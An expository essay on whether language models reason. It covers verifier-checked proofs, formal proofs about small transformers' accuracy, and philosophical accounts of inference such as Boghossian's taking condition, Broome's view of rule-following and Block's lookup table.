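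The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find such proofs, and served as a chain of thought. They made the model much better at finding proofs, but the verifier never read them. The model also learned to do more than copy the steps, because it proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than its training examples contained.

The model trained on answers alone was right most often, but the last model in the table is more useful to someone asking about one particular pair. When the verifier accepts its proof, the answer is certainly right. When the verifier does not accept the proof, as in 4% of cases, the user knows not to rely on the answer, though it was often right.

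The method needs a verifier for each kind of question, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task. Current models already meet much the same standard for formally stated mathematics when they write proofs for Lean, but nobody has a sound verifier for most questions in ordinary language.

Amit and colleagues note that training large models with rewards from verifiers has since become common. Such training can make correct answers more frequent, but answers that reach users without being checked by a verifier are not guaranteed to be correct.

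### Proofs about the weights

A model's weights are fixed numbers, so in principle a mathematician can prove theorems about what it will do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves such theorems for 151 very small, single-layer transformers that had learned to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four such numbers, few enough to test them all. Doing so proves the model's accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. To look for shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the models do the task. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network then copies whatever it attends to.

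One shorter proof uses the fact that if such a network is right on certain simple lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more complicated lists built from them. Other proofs rely more on the explanation and check even fewer cases.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simple lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
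| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 70.2% | 2 million |

The true accuracy is 99.9% in every row. The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is only approximately right, and the proof has to allow for the largest error that any small effect it leaves out could cause. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the network separately, these worst-case errors compounded until the guarantee was worthless, even though the actual errors were small. They name this as a main obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

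*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers that use the same method, but nothing comparable exists for a current language model. Testing every input to such a model is impossible, and nobody has an explanation of a whole large network accurate enough to replace it.

Such a proof would also have to cover a whole chain of thought, which can take thousands of forward passes, each using the output of the earlier ones. For the ball under the cups, the proof could take the same form as Robinson's argument about resolution. It would show that whenever the last place in the text is right, the network gives the highest probability to the right next place, however long the list of swaps. If the program always picks the most probable token, every place in the chain is then right. Sampling would weaken the guarantee because each step would have some chance of producing a wrong token, and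 the chance of at least one error would grow with the length of the list, as LeCun described.

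## Do philosophical accounts of inference include token generation?

Many philosophers define inference by how a thinker gets from premises to a conclusion rather than by how often the conclusion is right, so even a proof that a model never makes mistakes would not convince every philosopher that it reasons. One influential definition of this kind probably excludes language models, but it also excludes theorem provers.

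### The taking condition

Someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, asks what makes this an inference. The beliefs about rain cause the belief about the streets, but one thought can cause another without any inference. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, describes a depressed person in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" always causes a thought about the suffering in the world, though the person does not infer the second thought from the first.

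The rain supports the conclusion and the fun does not, but this difference does not explain why only the first case is an inference. People who draw conclusions from premises that do not support them are still reasoning, though badly. Boghossian therefore proposes the taking condition: to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. The depressed person does not meet this condition because they do not take the fun to support anything.

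The taking need not be slow or explicit, and in the rain example it is hardly noticeable. Boghossian argues that inference must involve it because it explains three facts. People blame each other for careless inferences, but not for the associations that come to mind. It would be odd to say "Pim is a lom, so Pim is a tarp, but being a lom is no reason to think so". An ordinary person cannot infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, because without going through a proof they cannot see that the axioms support it.

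### Whether language models fail the condition

The argument against language models runs as follows:

1. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason.
2. Taking is a state of the thinker as a whole, such as a belief or an intuition, and not of some subsystem.
3. Language models have no beliefs, intuitions or similar states.
4. Therefore, language models do not infer.

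In their survey of these debates, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) agree that the conclusion follows if models have no such states. Whether to accept the conclusion depends on whether the premises are true.

Premise 2 is meant to exclude automatic processes, such as those that make two equal lines look unequal in an optical illusion. Psychologists sometimes call these processes unconscious inferences. Boghossian does not object to the word, but points out that people are not responsible for what their visual systems do.

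Premise 3 is uncertain. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief requires both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act on them. They argue that language models have the internal states. In one of their examples, researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe of the model's hidden activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a square differently, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

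Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have the dispositions. A model that plans a programming task, tests its code and revises the plan seems to have beliefs about the code and to want it to work. But its goals come from the user, it usually remembers nothing from earlier sessions, and a small change in the prompt's wording can greatly change what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the varied behavior might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

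To meet the taking condition, a model would have to not only have beliefs but also represent the premises as supporting the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that representation. The word "so" in a chain of thought is weak evidence of this. Boghossian thinks that people use "so" to express taking, but a model might write it only because it is common in arguments, and experiments have shown that the reason before a "so" may not be what produced the answer. Better evidence would be a pattern in the hidden activations that encodes the support relation and whose removal stops the model from drawing the conclusion.

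### Objections to the condition

Several philosophers reject premise 1. Their oldest objection comes from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Suppose that someone accepts these premises and wants to reach the conclusion Z:

- A: Pim is a lom.
- B: Every lom is a tarp.
- Z: Pim is a tarp.

If taking A and B to support Z is a belief, its content is something like "if A and B are true, then Z is true" (C). But if C works as another premise, the thinker has to infer Z from A, B and C. That inference requires a further belief that A, B and C support Z, and so on forever. At some point the thinker has to draw the conclusion without adding another belief as a premise.

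McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue that taking cannot be an extra premise, and add that nobody has explained how else it leads a thinker to the conclusion. Boghossian offers the analogy of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and acts on this intention without inference. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the player hits a backhand only because they also believe the ball is coming to the left, and that combining this belief with the intention is a fast, unconscious inference.

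Justification raises a similar problem. If a detective believes that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it, that belief needs a justification too. The detective would normally get it by another inference, which would require another taking. Boghossian solves this by treating taking as an intuition, which can justify a belief without needing justification itself.

The condition also seems too demanding. Smithies describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" The toddler seems to know that their father is home, and it is hard to see how they could know this except by inference. But a toddler probably has no concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian could answer that nobody holds toddlers responsible for their reasoning. Smithies points out that nobody holds them responsible for their actions either, yet they clearly act for reasons.

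Carroll's regress is the most serious of these objections because it applies to adults as much as to toddlers. It makes it doubtful that every inference depends on taking, though some inferences do involve it, since people who check an argument before accepting it plainly consider whether the premises support the conclusion. Wright (2012) also concludes that philosophers should drop the taking condition. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes replacing it with the requirement that a theory of inference explain what is wrong with drawing a conclusion while judging the inference to be bad.

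McHugh and Way find it more plausible that a thinker must *treat* the premises as supporting the conclusion, that is, act in a way that would be appropriate only if the premises did support it. A model could do this without representing the support relation, but it would still need beliefs to count as inferring, because McHugh and Way regard inference as something a thinker does with beliefs.

### Following a rule

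Some philosophers define inference as following a rule. This definition has to distinguish following a rule from merely conforming to one, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity. According to *What Is It to Follow a Rule?*, an intuitive answer is that a follower intends to conform to the rule and acts on that intention. This leads to a regress like Carroll's, because applying a general intention to a particular case seems to require an inference, which under this definition would itself involve following a rule.

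In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) avoids the regress by defining rule-following as a disposition. A person follows a rule if they are disposed to act in a certain way and to have that act seem right to them relative to the rule. An act that seems right is open to correction. Someone who answers "54" when asked for nine sixes can check by subtracting 6 from 60, and if the results differed, the answer would no longer seem right. There is nothing to check when someone asked for a random number says "125".

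Broome thinks that this disposition is an implicit way of taking the premises to support the conclusion, so the account satisfies Boghossian's condition without requiring a separate belief that they do. He also counts mistaken inferences as reasoning, whether the reasoner slips while following the right rule or consistently follows a wrong one. Suppose a model is given the premise that every lom is a tarp and writes that every tarp is a lom. The mistake is a slip if the model withdraws this conclusion whenever it checks, but if it still accepts the conclusion after every check, it has been following a wrong rule.

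On this account, a model follows a rule if it applies the rule consistently to different subjects, and if checking leads it to keep the steps that fit the rule and withdraw the others. Existing experiments partly support the view that models do this. GPT-4.1 mini's mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi looked like slips because they did not recur on a second run, whereas o4-mini's persistent mistakes in Checker Jumping look more like the result of following a wrong rule. Reasoning models often withdraw inserted errors, but their accuracy falls sharply on deep proofs, so any disposition they have to follow rules does not extend to proofs of every length.

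It is less clear whether anything seems right to a model. Broome denies that seeming right is a feeling, but leaves open whether it is the disposition to correct oneself or an attitude which that disposition reveals. If it is the disposition, a model that corrects itself in the right way has everything the account requires. If it is a separate attitude, self-correction is only evidence for it, and we still need to know whether models have attitudes.

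Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, objects that seeming right is not enough even for people. In the paper's example, Tom believes that a demon marks people with spots before they die, so when he sees spots on Bob's face, he concludes that Bob will die soon. The spots happen to be a symptom of a fatal disease, so they do support the conclusion, as it seems to Tom. But his belief is unjustified, because he has no good reason to think that the spots are evidence. Valaris concludes that a theory of reasoning has to include a view of the evidence that can itself be rational or irrational. This is an argument for keeping a version of the taking condition, and a model that had only Broome's disposition would not meet it.

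### Logic and changes of belief

In the 1986 book *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman distinguished logic from reasoning. Logic is about which statements follow from which, while reasoning is a process in which a person changes their beliefs. Boghossian defines his subject as reasoning in this sense.

A person's beliefs can entail a statement that the person should not infer. Suppose someone believes that Pim is a lom and that every lom is a tarp, and then meets Pim, who is obviously not a tarp. These three statements cannot all be true, but logic does not determine which one to reject. The person might decide that Pim is not a lom, or that some loms are not tarps. Logic also does not determine which conclusions are worth drawing. "Pim is a lom" entails "Pim is a lom or the moon is made of cheese", but nobody should fill their mind with such consequences.

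Given the three statements, a resolution program derives a contradiction and stops, without choosing a premise to give up. A language model's chain of thought is often closer to what Harman calls reasoning than a formal proof is. For example, the model that counted the binary digits of 66666 rejected its first result after a second method contradicted it.

But the model changed its text, and Harman's definition requires a change of belief. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a thinker has a belief only if they can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, which might seem to rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model still adapts to information in its prompt, so its hidden activations can represent something new, though if those activations are beliefs, they are temporary.

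### Block's lookup table

Ned Block argued in 1981 that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior, as well as on the behavior itself. He described an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Within that length, it could pass for an intelligent person, but all it does is look things up. If reasoning also depends on how behavior is produced, a system could behave exactly like a reasoner without reasoning.

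The machine could also store chains of thought and, when asked about Pim, print a correct derivation followed by "Yes". This would be reasoning under both Zhou's definition and Kambhampati's, because neither depends on how the machine produced the text.

Like Block's machine, a transformer determines what comes next from the text so far. But a transformer is far too small to store the table. Even with only two sensible choices at each token, there would be about 10³⁰ conversations of 100 tokens, whereas a large model has around a trillion (10¹²) parameters. Millière and Buckner note that models memorize some passages word for word, but that they can memorize only a limited amount and also produce text that is not in their training data.

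Experiments show how small networks can learn to do more than memorize their training data. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. With much more training, it learned a method that treats numbers as positions on a circle, solved new sums, and discarded what it had memorized. In another experiment, researchers trained a network on Othello games but left out all those that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the network did equally well on the omitted games.

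So a language model is not Block's machine, but that does not mean it reasons. A system could also answer by blending similar examples or by combining many narrow shortcuts, and some researchers think the Othello network partly works this way. Block's argument still applies to accuracy scores, because even a perfect score does not show which of these processes produced the answers.

### Explanations without inference

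Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach a conclusion close to Block's. They focus on abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain the evidence, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. They argue that language models have a "stochastic core" and only appear to perform abduction. A model learns which words tend to follow others, and because people have written down so many explanations, its most likely continuations often look like explanations.

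Floridi and colleagues invent an example in which a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then says the battery is more likely "based on your description", although the user gave no description beyond the cold. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model has learned a pattern from people's answers, which often end by picking a likely cause. They add that a model offers hypotheses but does not test them, and tends to guess where a careful person would ask for more information. They apply this criticism to reasoning models too, because a hidden chain of thought is also a series of predicted tokens.

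The warning about untested hypotheses is reasonable, but the argument about the stochastic core is weak. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to conclude that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. The training objective determines what a network is rewarded for, but it doesn't determine how the network computes its predictions. Floridi and colleagues count a model as effectively stochastic even when it always picks the most probable token, because it learned from frequencies and started from random weights. The network that learned modular addition also started from random weights, but researchers identified the algorithm it learned.

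Floridi and colleagues also write that a language model "proves nothing". Models have since written proofs of major theorems that the proof checker Lean has verified. These proofs refute the claim about what models can produce, but they do not show that the models made inferences in Boghossian's sense.

### Four cases compared

Other philosophers define reasoning by the kind of computation involved, without requiring beliefs or responsibility. Millière and Buckner describe Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on particular content and those that apply the same procedure whatever the content. A model completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is an example of the first, and a program deriving "B" from "A" and "if A, then B" is an example of the second. Stricter versions of this approach also require sentence-like representations and a rule that preserves truth. More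 lenient ones allow mental maps and rules of thumb, so animals can qualify.

| Case | Takes the premises to support the conclusion | Follows a rule, in Broome's sense | Changes its beliefs | Uses the same procedure for any content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with pencil and paper | Yes, if they understand the steps | Yes | Yes, if they accept the result | Yes |
| Resolution prover | No | No | No | Yes |
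| Lookup table | No | No | No | No |
| Model writing a chain of thought | Probably not | Partly | Only if it has beliefs | Sometimes |

Someone working through a long proof on paper cannot keep every step in mind, so they rely on what they wrote earlier. Boghossian, following Tyler Burge, holds that this does not change what justifies the conclusion. Memory only preserves the earlier results for later use. A language model uses intermediate tokens in a similar way, so relying on written steps cannot disqualify it from making inferences. To meet the taking condition, the person must also understand the steps. A child who does long division by rote may not see why the steps support the answer, but still follows a rule in Broome's sense.

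**The lookup table.** It fails every test in the table, even though its output could be identical to the person's.

The evidence that language models reason is mixed. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained on short programs in which one variable refers to another, such as a = 3, b = a, c = b. It learned to trace c back to 3 by a procedure that did not depend on which letters or numbers appeared. Language models trained on ordinary text can also develop a general mechanism for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports structures that could support something like understanding, but notes that, unlike people, models use many different mechanisms in parallel. Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can meet the computational definitions of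 reasoning in principle, "if not in practice", while the case for reasoning in the more demanding sense remains weak.

A resolution prover derives a new clause because its code makes it cancel matching parts. It does not take the earlier clauses to support the new one. It may record which clauses the new one came from, but only after choosing the step, so the record is not the reason for the step. It also lacks Broome's disposition, because it does not reconsider a step after taking it.

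Boghossian's argument about built-in transitions leads to the same conclusion. A designer could build a creature that went straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, but Boghossian denies that this would be inference, because the creature would not have to approve of the step. A prover's steps are also built in. They are sound because Robinson chose a rule and proved it sound, so Robinson, not the prover, took the rule's premises to support its conclusion.

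A module that first confirmed that the premises support the conclusion would not help, because the program would still need a built-in step from that confirmation to the conclusion, which is Carroll's regress again.

The taking condition therefore does not support the claim that deduction programs reason and language models do not. A computational definition does count deduction programs as reasoners, but it also counts a language model whenever the model applies a general procedure.
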